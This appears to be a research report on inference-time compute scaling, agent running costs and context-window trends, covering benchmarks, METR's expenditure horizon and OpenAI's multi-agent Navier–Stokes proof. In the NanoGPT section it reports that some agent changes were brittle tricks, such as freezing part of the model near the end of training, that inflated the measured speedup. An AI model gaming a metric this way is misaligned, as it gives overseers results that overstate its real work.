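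Making several separate attempts sometimes improves answers when longer thinking does not. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten shorter ones that shared the same total budget, and counted a task as solved if any of the ten succeeded. The success rate rose from 50% to 78% on HealthBench and from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam. Longer runs hardly raise HealthBench scores, but repeated attempts can raise them substantially if there is a way to pick the best answer, which most medical questions lack.

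On the three benchmarks where models work with tools, splitting the budget into short runs added only 3 to 6 points, and only when the budget was large enough for each run to make progress. On FrontierMath, that took at least 9 million tokens in total. GPT-5.2, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did worse on FrontierMath with ten short runs than with one long one. Newer models benefit less from restarts, probably because they are better at detecting mistakes and changing approach within a run.

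### Agents that work for days

Epoch AI and METR built *MirrorCode*, a benchmark for much longer runs, in which an agent must recreate a whole program without seeing its source code. Its version must produce the same output as the original, including on hidden tests. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt a bioinformatics toolkit of about 16,000 lines in 14 hours and passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests. Epoch AI thinks the job would take an unaided engineer 2 to 17 weeks. One run on a larger program lasted 19 days without human help. The models may have seen some of the original programs in pretraining, but they succeeded on several that showed no sign of memorisation and failed on some that did.

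Copying a program suits an agent because the original shows the correct output. METR (2026) tested a more open-ended task, speeding up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. People compete publicly to train it to a fixed quality in the shortest time, and the agents started from a record of about 86 seconds. For each agent, METR looked for the budget at which a human with the same money would have achieved as much.

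GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to improve steadily, but the gains vanished when METR retested the final programs. Training times vary slightly from run to run, so an agent that tries hundreds of changes and keeps the best result will keep some that were just lucky. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made real improvements, but in METR's preliminary runs, where spending passed $10,000, the agents were better value than people only up to budgets of $0 to $3,000.

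Returns on this task flattened, though later for newer models. Even when $1,000 buys a better result from an agent than from a person, running the agent twice doesn't double the gain. METR thinks this is because an agent can find only certain kinds of improvement. Once it has found those, another run has little left to discover, while people continue to find others. METR also thinks the agents wasted money on experiments, but it doubts that a more efficient setup would have improved the best result much.

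### When more thinking hurts

Gema and colleagues built tasks on which longer reasoning lowers accuracy. In the simplest task, the model must count the fruits when someone has an apple and an orange, but the question also includes irrelevant probabilities or computer code. The answer is always two. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right with little or no reasoning, but with long reasoning its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% with the probabilities and to about 80% with the code. Its reasoning drew on all the information in the question, including the irrelevant parts.

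In another task, models predicted students' grades from their habits. With more reasoning, Opus 4 gave less weight to hours of study, the best predictor, and more to sleep and stress. Including a few examples of real students with their grades largely fixed the problem. Accuracy on ordinary arithmetic tests stayed high with longer reasoning, so the harm depended heavily on the task. It also depended on the model, as OpenAI's o3 was much less affected by the irrelevant probabilities.

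In one experiment, Gema and colleagues asked models to think more or less. In a second, they collected five answers to each question and sorted them by length. On questions with five distractions, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 70% on its shortest answers to 30% on its longest, but there was no such fall in the first experiment. A model tends to write more when it is already failing to solve a question, so its longest answers can be the least accurate even if length isn't the cause. The results for Opus 4 are stronger evidence that longer thinking does harm because they appeared in both experiments.

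*The Deterministic Horizon*, a 2026 paper, cites a finding by Wu and colleagues that accuracy first rises and then falls as reasoning gets longer, because errors build up with each step. It also cites Wang and colleagues, who found that wrong answers used 225% more tokens than right ones and switched between approaches far more often. Harder problems lead to both longer answers and more errors, so such figures don't establish that the extra thinking caused the mistakes.

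Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, worked out how much measured accuracy changes when it is averaged only over unfinished problems, as it is in many published curves. Suppose a model is working on four problems and has the right answer to three. If it finishes two of those three and keeps thinking about the other two problems, accuracy among the unfinished problems falls from 75% to 50%, although no answer has changed.

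They separated the two effects by following the same chains of thought over time. For a model with 7 billion parameters, accuracy among unfinished chains fell by 4.4 points between about 2,000 and 4,000 tokens. The chains that were still running improved by 20 points, but the average lost 24.4 points because chains on easier problems had finished. In all six models they studied, any drop in accuracy came from the harder problems that remained, not from worsening answers.

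Models sometimes abandon a right answer as they keep reasoning, but rarely. Zhou and colleagues took 379 places in a small model's reasoning where it already had the right answer and let it continue four times from each. Accuracy fell by 3.6 percentage points on average, with nearly all of the loss on a few problems. Even a perfect rule for when to stop would have raised accuracy by only about 2 percentage points, though it would have cut token use by 39%.

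*Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) reports larger losses. Across six models, accuracy at the end of thinking was 5.6 to 13.4 points lower than at its peak. Part of this gap may be due to chance, since the highest of many noisy measurements is usually a little too high. The paper also reports, as Zhou and colleagues do, that late thinking mostly changes nothing. Together, the results suggest that overthinking wastes a lot of tokens and lowers accuracy modestly.

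Nobody appears to have repeated Gema and colleagues' experiments on the frontier models of late 2026. Qwen3.5-2B, a small model from 2026, reached a right answer but ended with a wrong one in 1.9% of chains, compared with about 3.4% for the older small models. This may be a sign of improvement, but it is weak evidence about much larger models. In the HealthBench runs, which included models from 2026, frontier models still sometimes replaced good answers with worse ones.

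### The Apple puzzles

A different worry is that reasoning models fail completely once a problem is hard enough, however long they think. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025), a widely discussed paper from Apple, made this case by testing models on puzzles whose size could be increased step by step. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another without putting a larger disk on a smaller one.

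On small puzzles, models without extended reasoning did as well or better and used fewer tokens. On medium ones, the reasoning models did clearly better. On large ones, every model's accuracy fell to zero. Near that point, the reasoning models also began to use fewer tokens for reasoning, although they had plenty of their 64,000 left, which suggests that a larger budget would not have helped.

*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a reply written largely by Claude Opus, objected that some of the puzzles were impossible and that the test did not separate reasoning from writing out a long answer. The Tower of Hanoi takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves for n disks, which is 255 for 8 disks and 4,095 for 12. A model that gets 99.9% of moves right would complete the 8-disk puzzle 77% of the time and the 12-disk puzzle 2% of the time. Its accuracy would seem to collapse even though it was equally good at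 every step. At about ten tokens a move, a 13-disk solution would not fit in 64,000 tokens, and a model that could predict this might reasonably stop early.

In another of the puzzles, players swap red and blue checkers along a line. With ten of each colour, the solution takes only 120 moves, which fits easily in a model's output, yet the models' accuracy collapsed on this type of puzzle too. The reply is right that the number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty, but it doesn't explain why the models did so badly on puzzles with such short solutions. The experiment did show a real limit of early 2025 models working without tools.

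Nobody seems to have repeated this test on 2026 frontier models either. MirrorCode shows that newer agents can work on a task for days, but those agents can run code and check the result, which the models in Apple's experiment could not do. A model with a programming tool can also solve the Tower of Hanoi by writing a few lines of code. The collapse matters less in practice than it did, but nobody has shown that it has gone away.

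### Ten thousand agents on one problem

The largest published example of inference-time compute is OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, described in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). The problem asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down, with speeds growing without limit, when the motion starts smoothly. OpenAI proved that they can if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

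On September 1, OpenAI set groups of agents to work on all the open Millennium problems and a few others. The agents could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and send messages within their group. For the Navier–Stokes problem, some groups tried to prove that fluid motion always stays smooth, while others tried to find a breakdown. Nearly 100 agents took about 50 hours to solve an easier version of the question, for a fluid with no viscosity and no outside force. OpenAI then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution to build on. It also shared the best ideas from each group with the others.

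The successful group had about 10,000 agents working at once and finished about 88 hours after the start. GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours turning the proof into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Work on the problem took about 130 billion output tokens. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that these tokens cost millions of dollars. According to Scientific American, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleges that OpenAI adopted his method after hearing of his progress. OpenAI denies having seen his work before he published it.

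The 130 billion tokens come to about 13 million for each of the 10,000 agents, not far from the budgets in AISI's tests. The run was therefore exceptional more for the number of agents than for how long each one worked. If each agent had worked alone with a one in 10,000 chance of finding the proof, the formula for repeated attempts would give a 63% chance that at least one succeeded. But the agents shared partial results, which is far more efficient when a proof needs several ideas that no single attempt is likely to produce. Because a computer checked the proof, OpenAI did not have to rely on a vote or on the agents' confidence.

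The run can't show how much the extra compute contributed, because OpenAI didn't report how often smaller groups succeed. In May, after one of its models disproved a well-known conjecture about distances between points in the plane, OpenAI (2026) did measure how often its models solved that problem with different amounts of thinking. For Navier–Stokes there is one success, and OpenAI switched to a better version of the model partway through the run.

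The quality of the model was probably essential to the Navier–Stokes proof. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* finds that, for a given amount of training compute, thinking beyond some threshold stops improving results. OpenAI says the model that produced the proof was significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra. It could gain more from 10,000 agents than an older model could, but it had not solved the other Millennium problems OpenAI tried it on by the time the run ended.

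## Is progress being bought with rising running costs?

Progress is to some extent being bought with rising running costs. On three benchmarks, the cost of running whichever model held the record rose 3- to 18-fold a year between April 2024 and November 2025. Over the same period, the price of matching a given score fell 5- to 10-fold a year, so new abilities are expensive at first but soon become cheap. It is less clear whether AI agents are becoming more expensive relative to the people who could do the same work.

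Longer thinking adds to the cost of every answer. If each step up in ability took ten times as many tokens as the last, a chart of ability against time would show steady progress while the cost per task grew tenfold with every step, until no customer could pay it. Ord's split of the gains from reasoning models makes this a serious concern. He attributed to longer answers 15 of the 24 points gained on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 45 of the 49 gained on a practice mathematics competition, though the split depends on whether longer answers are counted first or second.

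### Ord's hourly rate

Rising running costs could easily go unnoticed in METR's time horizons, because METR gives each model enough tokens for its results to stop improving, whatever that costs. In December 2025, Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* proposed checking for this by taking a task at the model's 50% time horizon and dividing the cost of running the model on it by the hours a person would need. If running a model on a task costs $60 and a programmer would need two hours to do it, the model's hourly cost is $30, however long the model itself takes.

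Ord used METR's chart of time horizon against spending. Human labour costs about $120 an hour on the chart, regardless of task length. Each model's time horizon rises steeply with spending at first and then flattens, so its hourly cost is lowest at a point Ord calls the sweet spot. Beyond that point, longer tasks cost more per hour.

| | Hourly cost at its lowest | Hourly cost on longer tasks |
|---|---|---|
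| Grok 4 | $0.40 | $13 where its curve levels off |
| GPT-5 | At most $13 | $13 on 45-minute tasks, $120 on 2-hour tasks |
| o3 | $40 | $350 on 1.5-hour tasks |
| Human programmer | $120 | About $120 |

By these figures, GPT-5 costs about $10 on a 45-minute task and $240 on a two-hour one. The longer task is 2.7 times as long and costs about 25 times as much. At that rate, doubling a task's length multiplies its cost by nearly ten.

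The model also fails half the time at its time horizon. One measure that METR reviews divides the cost of an attempt by its chance of success to get the expected cost of a right answer if the user can keep retrying. For GPT-5 on two-hour tasks, that is $480, twice what a human would cost. Even this is optimistic, since retrying doesn't help on tasks that the model always fails, and someone has to check the results.

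Ord found moderate evidence that the hourly costs of AI agents were rising exponentially. If so, practical use of agents will fall further and further behind METR's trend.

Ord acknowledges a major weakness in his evidence. The highest costs are all for OpenAI's models, whose prices METR had only estimated, based on o1. He thinks the true costs could be several times lower. A later METR chart, which counts tokens instead of dollars, shows a smaller gap between OpenAI's reasoning models and the others, although models with longer time horizons still use more tokens. Ord also compared costs with time horizons, not release dates. The lowest hourly cost was the same for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in 2024, and Grok 4, a far more capable model released in July 2025.

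### Longer tasks or worse value?

Larger tasks take a model more tokens, just as they take a person more hours. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* argues that this growth in cost is harmless. Suppose an old model can do 15-minute tasks for $5, and its successor can do two-hour tasks for $40. The cost per task has risen eightfold, but both models cost $20 per hour of human work, and the next model could repeat the improvement. If the successor needed $400, or $200 per hour of human work, its ability to do longer tasks would have come partly from raising the hourly cost toward and past that of a human, which can happen only once.

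Redwood expects a model's cost to grow in proportion to the length of the task up to some point, after which extra spending achieves less and less. A better model moves that point towards longer tasks. Redwood suspects most progress in 2025 was of this kind, with exceptions such as the AI systems that reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Its charts are illustrations with invented numbers, so they can't show which kind of progress took place.

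Some measurements support the general picture. AISI found that the compute an agent needs grows roughly in proportion to the time a task takes a human, or a little more slowly, and Ord's figures for GPT-5 show the steep part of the curve that follows. Redwood and Ord disagree mainly about which part of the curve new models have been improving. o1 had a time horizon of about 40 minutes, so the 45-minute tasks that GPT-5 did for $10 were near the limit of what o1 could do at any price. An analyst who looks only at GPT-5's most expensive tasks will miss that gain.

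A reader of Redwood's post suggested a simple test, which is to check whether costs double faster than time horizons do. The difference between the two rates gives the trend in hourly cost:

1/T(hourly cost) = 1/T(cost per task) − 1/T(time horizon)

Hourly cost is the cost per task divided by the time horizon. If time horizons double every four months and the cost per task doubles every three, hourly cost doubles each year. If the cost per task instead doubles every six months, hourly cost halves each year.

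The test is hard to apply because METR's total spending on a model can be many times what the result required. When Ord asked METR for its spending on each model, METR explained that it often keeps spending far beyond the point where a model stops improving. The answer also depends on whether one compares models at their cheapest or at their limits.

The best systematic cost data come from other benchmarks. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) multiplied the tokens each model used on a benchmark by the lowest market price at the time. They found that the cost of a record score rose 3- to 18-fold a year, doubling every three to eight months. Time horizons have doubled about every six months since GPT-2, so costs could be rising faster or slower than time horizons.

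The questions in these benchmarks stay the same, so a person would charge as much to answer them in 2025 as in 2024, and longer tasks can't explain the higher cost. But the cost rose from almost nothing. Among the models that offered the best value at some point, the median cost of the whole GPQA Diamond test was about 8 cents, less than any expert would charge for a single question.

Gundlach and colleagues also estimated how fast scores would have risen with costs held constant. Among the best-value models, this adjustment cut the rate of progress on GPQA Diamond by about half. For mathematics and software engineering, the trend among record-setting models was only 12% to 14% faster than the cost-adjusted one. Rising spending therefore explains much of the progress on GPQA Diamond but little of it in mathematics and software engineering. The GPQA result is fragile, because adjusting for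 cost made no difference among the seven models that had set records, though seven are too few to separate the effect of time from that of spending.

### The falling price of a fixed result

| Benchmark | Yearly fall in the price of a given score | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3x | 2.4x to 11.5x |
| Practice mathematics competition | 11.7x | 5.3x to 25.9x |
| SWE-bench Verified (software engineering) | 4.7x | 0.7x to 32x |

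These estimates from Gundlach and colleagues cover the best-value models. The one for software engineering is too uncertain to rule out that prices didn't fall at all. For models that anyone can download and run, where competition keeps profit margins low, prices fell about 4.6x a year. After removing the effect of cheaper chips, Gundlach and colleagues attribute about 3x a year to better methods. Prices also fell faster for high scores than for low ones. On GPQA Diamond, they fell about 31x a year for the highest scores and 1.7x for the lowest.

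Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a reply to Ord, also puts the fall at very roughly 5x to 10x a year. To score roughly 27% on FrontierMath, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens in April 2025, and GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million that December. GPT-5.2's tokens cost more each, so the total cost fell only about threefold in eight months, or about 5x a year.

Older estimates of the fall in prices were far higher. In 2025, Epoch AI reported that the price per token of reaching a given benchmark score fell by 9x to 900x a year, depending on the benchmark and score, including 40x for matching GPT-4 on science questions. That measure missed the extra cost when a reasoning model produces many more tokens to reach the same score, and Epoch AI no longer considers the study good evidence on this question.

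Prices fall because chips improve, smaller models learn to imitate larger ones, and newer models need fewer tokens. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power a dollar buys has grown 49% a year since 2023. Serving models has also become more efficient. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* from November 2026 estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while the computing power behind it grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of computing power could therefore do about 1.8 times as much agent work.

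The fall in running costs could slow down. Epoch AI suspects that models below some size can't be good general agents, however well they are trained to imitate larger ones. Small models trained this way also tend to do better on benchmarks than in other uses, so the measured fall may be overstated. And if demand outgrows the supply of chips, Epoch AI expects access to the best models to become more expensive and ordinary users to move to smaller ones.

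Developers can also reduce running costs by spending more on training. MIRI estimates that a developer who uses a tenth of the training compute needs about 25 times as much inference-time compute to get the same result. Within limits, developers can substitute either kind of compute for the other, so a company that expects heavy use has good reason to train a stronger model instead of using more inference-time compute on a weaker one.

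### How both trends can be true

An invented example shows how falling prices and growing token use combine. Suppose that each year the longest task the best model can do becomes four times as long and takes 12 times as many tokens, while the price per token halves. Suppose also that newer models need fewer tokens for old tasks, so the cost of any given task falls by a factor of seven each year.

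| | At the start | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest task the best model can do | 2 hours | 8 hours | 32 hours |
| Tokens used on that task | 10 million | 120 million | 1.44 billion |
| Price per million tokens | $4 | $2 | $1 |
| Cost of that task | $40 | $240 | $1,440 |
| Cost per hour of human work | $20 | $30 | $45 |
| Cost of the original 2-hour task | $40 | About $6 | Less than $1 |

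The cost of the hardest task has risen 36-fold in two years, and the hourly cost has slightly more than doubled. But the two-hour task now costs about a fiftieth of its original price.

If this continued, the hourly cost would pass a programmer's $120 after about four and a half years. After that, the newest abilities would at first cost more than human work. A task that started at twice the human price would become competitive about four months later. But the starting price would rise by half each year relative to the human price, so the delay would grow by about two and a half months a year. As a result, the abilities available at a competitive price would advance about a sixth more slowly than METR's trend.

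Ord's prediction of a growing lag therefore holds in this example, but the result is a mild slowdown, not a plateau. The size of the slowdown depends heavily on how fast prices fall. If the cost of a given task only halved each year, the lag would grow by seven months a year, and affordable ability would advance at less than two thirds of the pace of the trend.

### The budget at which people become better value

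Hourly cost suits tasks with a clear end, but not open-ended work such as making a program faster, where more money can always buy further improvement. In July 2026, METR proposed the expenditure horizon for such work. It is the largest x for which s_A(x) ≥ s_H(x), where s_A(x) is what an agent achieves with x dollars and s_H(x) is what people achieve with the same money. The agent is better value until spending passes that budget, after which people are. If an agent beats people at every budget, there is no largest x and the horizon is undefined.

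METR tried the measure on the contest to speed up NanoGPT's training. To estimate the human curve, it interviewed two leading contributors, who had put about 140 hours into six changes that together cut training time by 9.8%. That is about 14 hours of work per percentage point. METR also had Claude Opus 4.6 use the code to estimate the effort behind all the changes, then raised the estimates by 58% because those for the six changes had been too low. This gave about 16 hours of work per 1%, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. The true figure may well be higher, because the estimate leaves out most of the time that contributors spent thinking and talking about ideas.

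Six AI models then worked alone, spending up to $10,000 each. People would gain about 4% for that money, at $2,500 per 1%. Claude Opus 4.8 gained about 1.5% and GPT-5.5 about 1%. Opus 4.8 had the highest expenditure horizon at $3,300, and GPT-5.5 was second at $2,300. Two older models, GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, had horizons of zero.

The dollar figures depend strongly on the estimate of human effort. If people could gain 1% for $1,000, Opus 4.8's horizon would fall to $120. If they needed $10,000, it would rise to $14,400. The speed gains also overstate the quality of the agents' work. The contest's maintainer would have accepted changes worth about 60% of Opus 4.8's gain and half of GPT-5.5's. Some of the other changes were brittle tricks, such as freezing part of the model just before the end of the run.

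The agents mostly adjusted settings, and they ran out of useful adjustments long before they had spent their money, so the price of tokens was not the main obstacle. Experiments on rented chips made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs, which means free tokens would have cut the cost of those runs by at most about 30%.

METR's test did not include the newest models available when it was published. The news site The Decoder notes that it left out Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. Anthropic reports that Opus 5 matches earlier performance with 26% fewer steps on average, but that saving would barely change a curve that has already flattened. A wider range of ideas would help more. Opus 5 scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games without instructions, where Opus 4.8 had scored 1.5%. That suggests it is much better at exploring, but the games are very different from optimising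 a training program.

METR's test also doesn't cover people working with agents, which is how most researchers use them. OpenAI's researchers evidently think working this way justifies a lot of computing. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices OpenAI charges customers, had recently been doubling about every month. The estimate doesn't separate growth in the number of tasks from growth in tokens per task, so it can't show whether each task is becoming more expensive.

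## Have context windows stopped growing?

The largest context windows have hardly grown since 2024. The leading models of late 2026 from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all accept about a million tokens, half of what Google offered in May 2024. Over the same period, models became far better at using a long input, and developers built ways for an agent to keep working after its window fills. The million-token window looks more like a commercial choice than a technical limit, although some work would benefit from a longer one.

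### From 2,048 tokens to a million

GPT-3 accepted 2,048 tokens in 2020, or about 1,500 words. A few years later, Rickard's *The Context Length Observation* proposed a rule like Moore's law, with the maximum doubling about every two years. Windows were already growing much faster. GPT-4 accepted at most 32,000 tokens in June 2023, and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro accepted 2 million eleven months later.

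| Date | Model | Advertised window, in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | GPT-3 | 2,048 |
| 2023 | GPT-4 | 8,192, later up to 128,000 |
| July 2023 | Claude 2 | 100,000 |
| November 2023 | Claude 2.1 | 200,000 |
| May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2 million |
| April 2025 | Llama 4 Scout | 10 million |
| April 2025 | GPT-4.1 | 1 million |
| August 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 | 1 million, up from 200,000 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 | 400,000 |
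| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 1,050,000 |
| October 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | about 1 million |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 1 million |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 1,050,000 |

Rickard gives the figures for GPT-3 and GPT-4, and Epoch AI collected most of the others up to mid-2025. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Unveils 5X Expansion for Claude’s Prompt Window* reports the later upgrade to Claude Sonnet 4, and Harvey's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.2 ‘Garlic’ with 400K Context Window for Enterprise Coding* (2025) gives the GPT-5.2 figure. The newest limits come from OpenAI's developer page *GPT-6 Astra*, Anthropic's *Models overview*, TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra* and 杨's *谷歌 Gemini 4 Argon 上线，输出词元上限 100 万个* (2026).

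In 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the longest context windows had grown about 30x a year since mid-2023, with a 90% confidence interval of 10x to 50x. It does not appear to have updated the estimate. At 30x a year, a window of one million tokens in June 2025 would have grown to about 120 million by November 2026. The estimate was probably already too high in 2025. Epoch AI fitted the trend to models whose windows were among the ten longest at their release, but its data for 2023 included so few models that Llama 2 qualified with a window of only 4,000 tokens.

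Meta's Llama 4 Scout is the main exception, with an advertised window of 10 million tokens. The leading companies haven't advertised windows that large. Epoch AI estimated that Scout's accuracy on two tests of long inputs dropped below 80% at a length of 464 tokens.

More developers now offer million-token context windows. In June, Morph's *LLM Context Window Comparison (2026)* (2026) counted thirteen models with windows of at least a million tokens. Anthropic now offers a million-token window on all four of its current models, including Haiku 5.5, the cheapest.

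The limit on how much a model can write in one answer has kept rising. Claude Opus 4 could produce at most 32,000 tokens, and Anthropic's current models can produce 128,000. Google raised its limit from 64,000 to about a million with Gemini 4 Argon, according to Eastern Eye's *Google is giving its newest AI model a million-token memory*. In one of Google's examples, Argon replaced 32,000 lines of code in a video decoder. At ten tokens a line, a replacement of similar length would take about 320,000 tokens, five times Google's old limit. But Argon's input, chain of thought and answer share a single million-token window, so filling it with documents leaves no room for a long answer.

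### Why length is costly

Attention is the operation that relates each token to the earlier ones. In every layer, the model gives each token a key and a value, both lists of numbers. It compares a new token with all the earlier keys, then adds up the corresponding values, giving more weight to those whose keys match best. An input of n tokens therefore has about n²/2 pairs to compare, and doubling the length quadruples the work. There are about 8.6 billion pairs at 131,072 tokens and 500 billion at a million.

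In a model with the dimensions of Meta's Llama 3 70B, attention needs as much compute as everything else combined once there are about 53,000 earlier tokens, and about 19 times as much once there are a million. The model has 70 billion parameters and 80 layers, each with 64 attention heads that compare tokens using 128 numbers. Each head takes about 512 operations per pair of tokens, half to compare them and half to add in the value. Across all heads and layers, that is 2.6 million operations for every earlier token. The rest of the model takes about 140 billion operations per token, at two per parameter.

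The model keeps all the keys and values in its cache. In this example, groups of eight heads share one key and one value, so each layer stores only 8 of each per token. With 2 bytes per number, the cache grows with each token by:

2 × 80 layers × 8 heads × 128 numbers × 2 bytes = 327,680 bytes

That is about 0.33 MB. An Nvidia H100 chip has 80 GB of memory, which gives these requirements for a single conversation:

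| Length in tokens | Size of the cache | H100 chips needed to hold it |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3.3 GB | Part of one |
| 131,072 | 43 GB | 1 |
| 1 million | 328 GB | 5 |
| 10 million | 3.3 TB | 41 |

The parameters take only 140 GB, and many users can share one copy, but each conversation needs its own cache unless several begin with the same text. The memory that holds a million-token conversation could instead hold a hundred conversations of 10,000 tokens each.

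A large cache also slows the model down, because the chips have to read all of it for every token they generate. Eight H100s would need about 12 milliseconds to read 328 GB, so they could generate at most about 80 tokens a second in that conversation, even if they did nothing else. The leading companies don't publish their models' dimensions and have probably found ways to shrink the cache, but any model that keeps a key and a value for every token has the same problem.

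OpenAI's prices reflect the cost of processing long inputs. GPT-6 Astra's input normally costs $10 per million tokens. If a request exceeds 272,000 input tokens, OpenAI doubles the input price and raises the output price by half for the whole request. An input of 272,000 tokens costs $2.72, one of 300,000 costs $6, and the maximum of 922,000 costs $18.44.

Other companies' prices suggest that long inputs have become cheaper to serve. When Anthropic gave Claude Sonnet 4 a million-token window in August 2025, it doubled the input price above 200,000 tokens. By June 2026, according to Morph, filling a million-token window cost $10 on Claude Fable 5, apparently at the ordinary price per token, and $0.14 on DeepSeek V4 Flash.

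Reusing a cache is much cheaper than building one, which matters for agents because the model receives the whole conversation again at each step. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists a price of $8 per million tokens for new input and $0.20 for input already in the cache. Input for an agent that takes 100 steps with 900,000 tokens in its window would cost $720 at the full price, or $18 at the cached price plus the cost of creating the cache. Without this saving, few customers could afford to use long windows for agents.

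### How much of the window can a model use?

Until recently, models used long inputs badly. Paulsen (2025), in *Context Is What You Need*, collected hundreds of thousands of data points on several models and found significant differences between the advertised context window and the longest input each model handled well.

Developers used to demonstrate long windows with needle-in-a-haystack tests, in which the tester hides one sentence in a long text and asks the model about it. Hong, Troynikov and Huber (2025) point out in *Context Rot* that models get nearly perfect scores on these tests. The task is too easy because the question usually shares words with the hidden sentence, which also tends to stand out from the text around it. A keyword search would often find it too. Reading a long contract takes more than a single lookup, because the reader needs to notice when a clause on page 300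 changes the meaning of one on page 12.

RULER, a set of tests from Nvidia, includes harder tasks, such as finding many needles at once, following a chain of references through the text, and working out which words occur most often in the whole input. In *Do long context windows actually work?*, danjcleary compared RULER with two other sets of tests and found that they broadly agreed. Most models began to get worse between 16,000 and 64,000 tokens, and even OpenAI's o3-pro did much worse beyond 100,000.

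NoLiMa, a 2025 test, removes the words shared by the question and the relevant sentence, so a model can't find the answer by matching words. The text might mention that a character lives next to the Louvre, and the question would be which character has been to Paris. The model has to know that the Louvre is in Paris to recognise the relevant sentence.

Hong and colleagues kept tasks simple and varied the length of the input, so that harder questions could not explain a drop in performance. In one task, the model had to copy out a long series of repeated words. Even so, the 18 models they tested became increasingly unreliable as the input grew. Their employer, Chroma, develops software that retrieves short relevant passages for AI models, so it benefits if customers distrust long inputs. But the result agrees with those from other tests of the time. According to a 2024 paper in an annotated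 list by glennklockwood, Llama 3 could effectively use only half of its 128,000-token window.

Effective length was improving quickly even then. Epoch AI estimated the input length at which each model's accuracy would fall to 80%, averaging the results of a test on understanding stories and one on retrieving passages from a conversation. The longest rose more than 250-fold in nine months, to about 877,000 tokens for the June 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro. OpenAI's o3 reached about 126,000 tokens of its 200,000-token window, while GPT-4.1 reached only 2,400 of its one million.

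These effective lengths are very rough estimates. Two releases of Gemini 2.5 Pro with the same date in their names, March 25, were estimated at about 123,000 and 14,000 tokens. The story test stopped at 192,000 tokens, so any greater length on it is an extrapolation. One very large result can also dominate an average of two. Epoch AI's own estimate of the yearly growth in effective length ranges from 200x to 20,000x.

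Reasoning seems to have contributed to the improvement. Epoch AI's data list some models twice, once apparently with an allowance of 8,000 tokens for reasoning. With that allowance, the effective length of Claude Sonnet 4 rose from about 2,600 tokens to 13,500, and that of Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 18,000 to 142,000. A model that can write out what it has found has less to keep track of in a single pass through the text.

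### Scores at a million tokens

The passage-retrieval test, called MRCR, is also the one with the most useful results from 2026. It uses a long conversation that contains several very similar passages, such as eight poems on the same subject, and the model must reproduce a particular one, for example the third. With eight such passages, a model that merely finds something relevant will usually pick the wrong one. Results on the second version of this test show how fast models improved:

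| Model | Around 256,000 tokens or more | Up to a million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 45.4% | 24.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 63.9% | Longer than its window |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91.9% to 93.0% | 76.0% to 78.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.5% | 73.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100.0% | 96.3% |

Aigazine reported the first three rows in early 2026, for inputs of 256,000 and a million tokens. OpenAI published the last two, for inputs of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens and 512,000 to a million. The input lengths don't match exactly, so the small difference between Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol doesn't mean much. The gain from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra is much larger, with the share of wrong answers on the longest inputs falling from about 26% to 4%.

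In June 2025, the best model on Epoch AI's measure scored above 80% on the eight-passage test only with inputs of up to about 8,000 tokens. Fifteen months later, GPT-6 Astra scored above 80% with inputs of more than 512,000 tokens. If the two versions of the test are comparable, effective context length on this task grew at least 64-fold while advertised context windows stayed the same size.

MRCR still tests retrieval, so a model could do well on it without being able to reason about everything it has read. GraphWalks comes closer to testing that reasoning. It gives the model a long list of connections in a network to follow from one point to the next, so the answer isn't in any one place. Gemini 4 Neon scored 95.2% on GraphWalks with inputs of 256,000 to a million tokens, according to NDTV Profit's *Google Rolls Out Gemini 4 Neon With One Million-Token Context Window*.

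Both tests are now close to saturation at a million tokens. They can't show how well these models would handle 10 million, or how well the models understand a large body of ordinary documents, where the important connections are less explicit than in a list. Companies also choose which test results to publish. OpenAI's table has no MRCR results for Anthropic's or Google's newest models, so frontier models can't be compared directly.

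### Cheaper attention

Models can support longer inputs by using sparse attention, which compares each new token with only some of the earlier ones. If the model selects 2,000 out of a million, the number of full comparisons falls 500-fold. The model still needs a quick way to choose those 2,000, and it will miss anything important that the selection leaves out. It usually has to keep the whole cache as well, since a later token might need any part of it. DeepSeek adopted a form of sparse attention in 2025.

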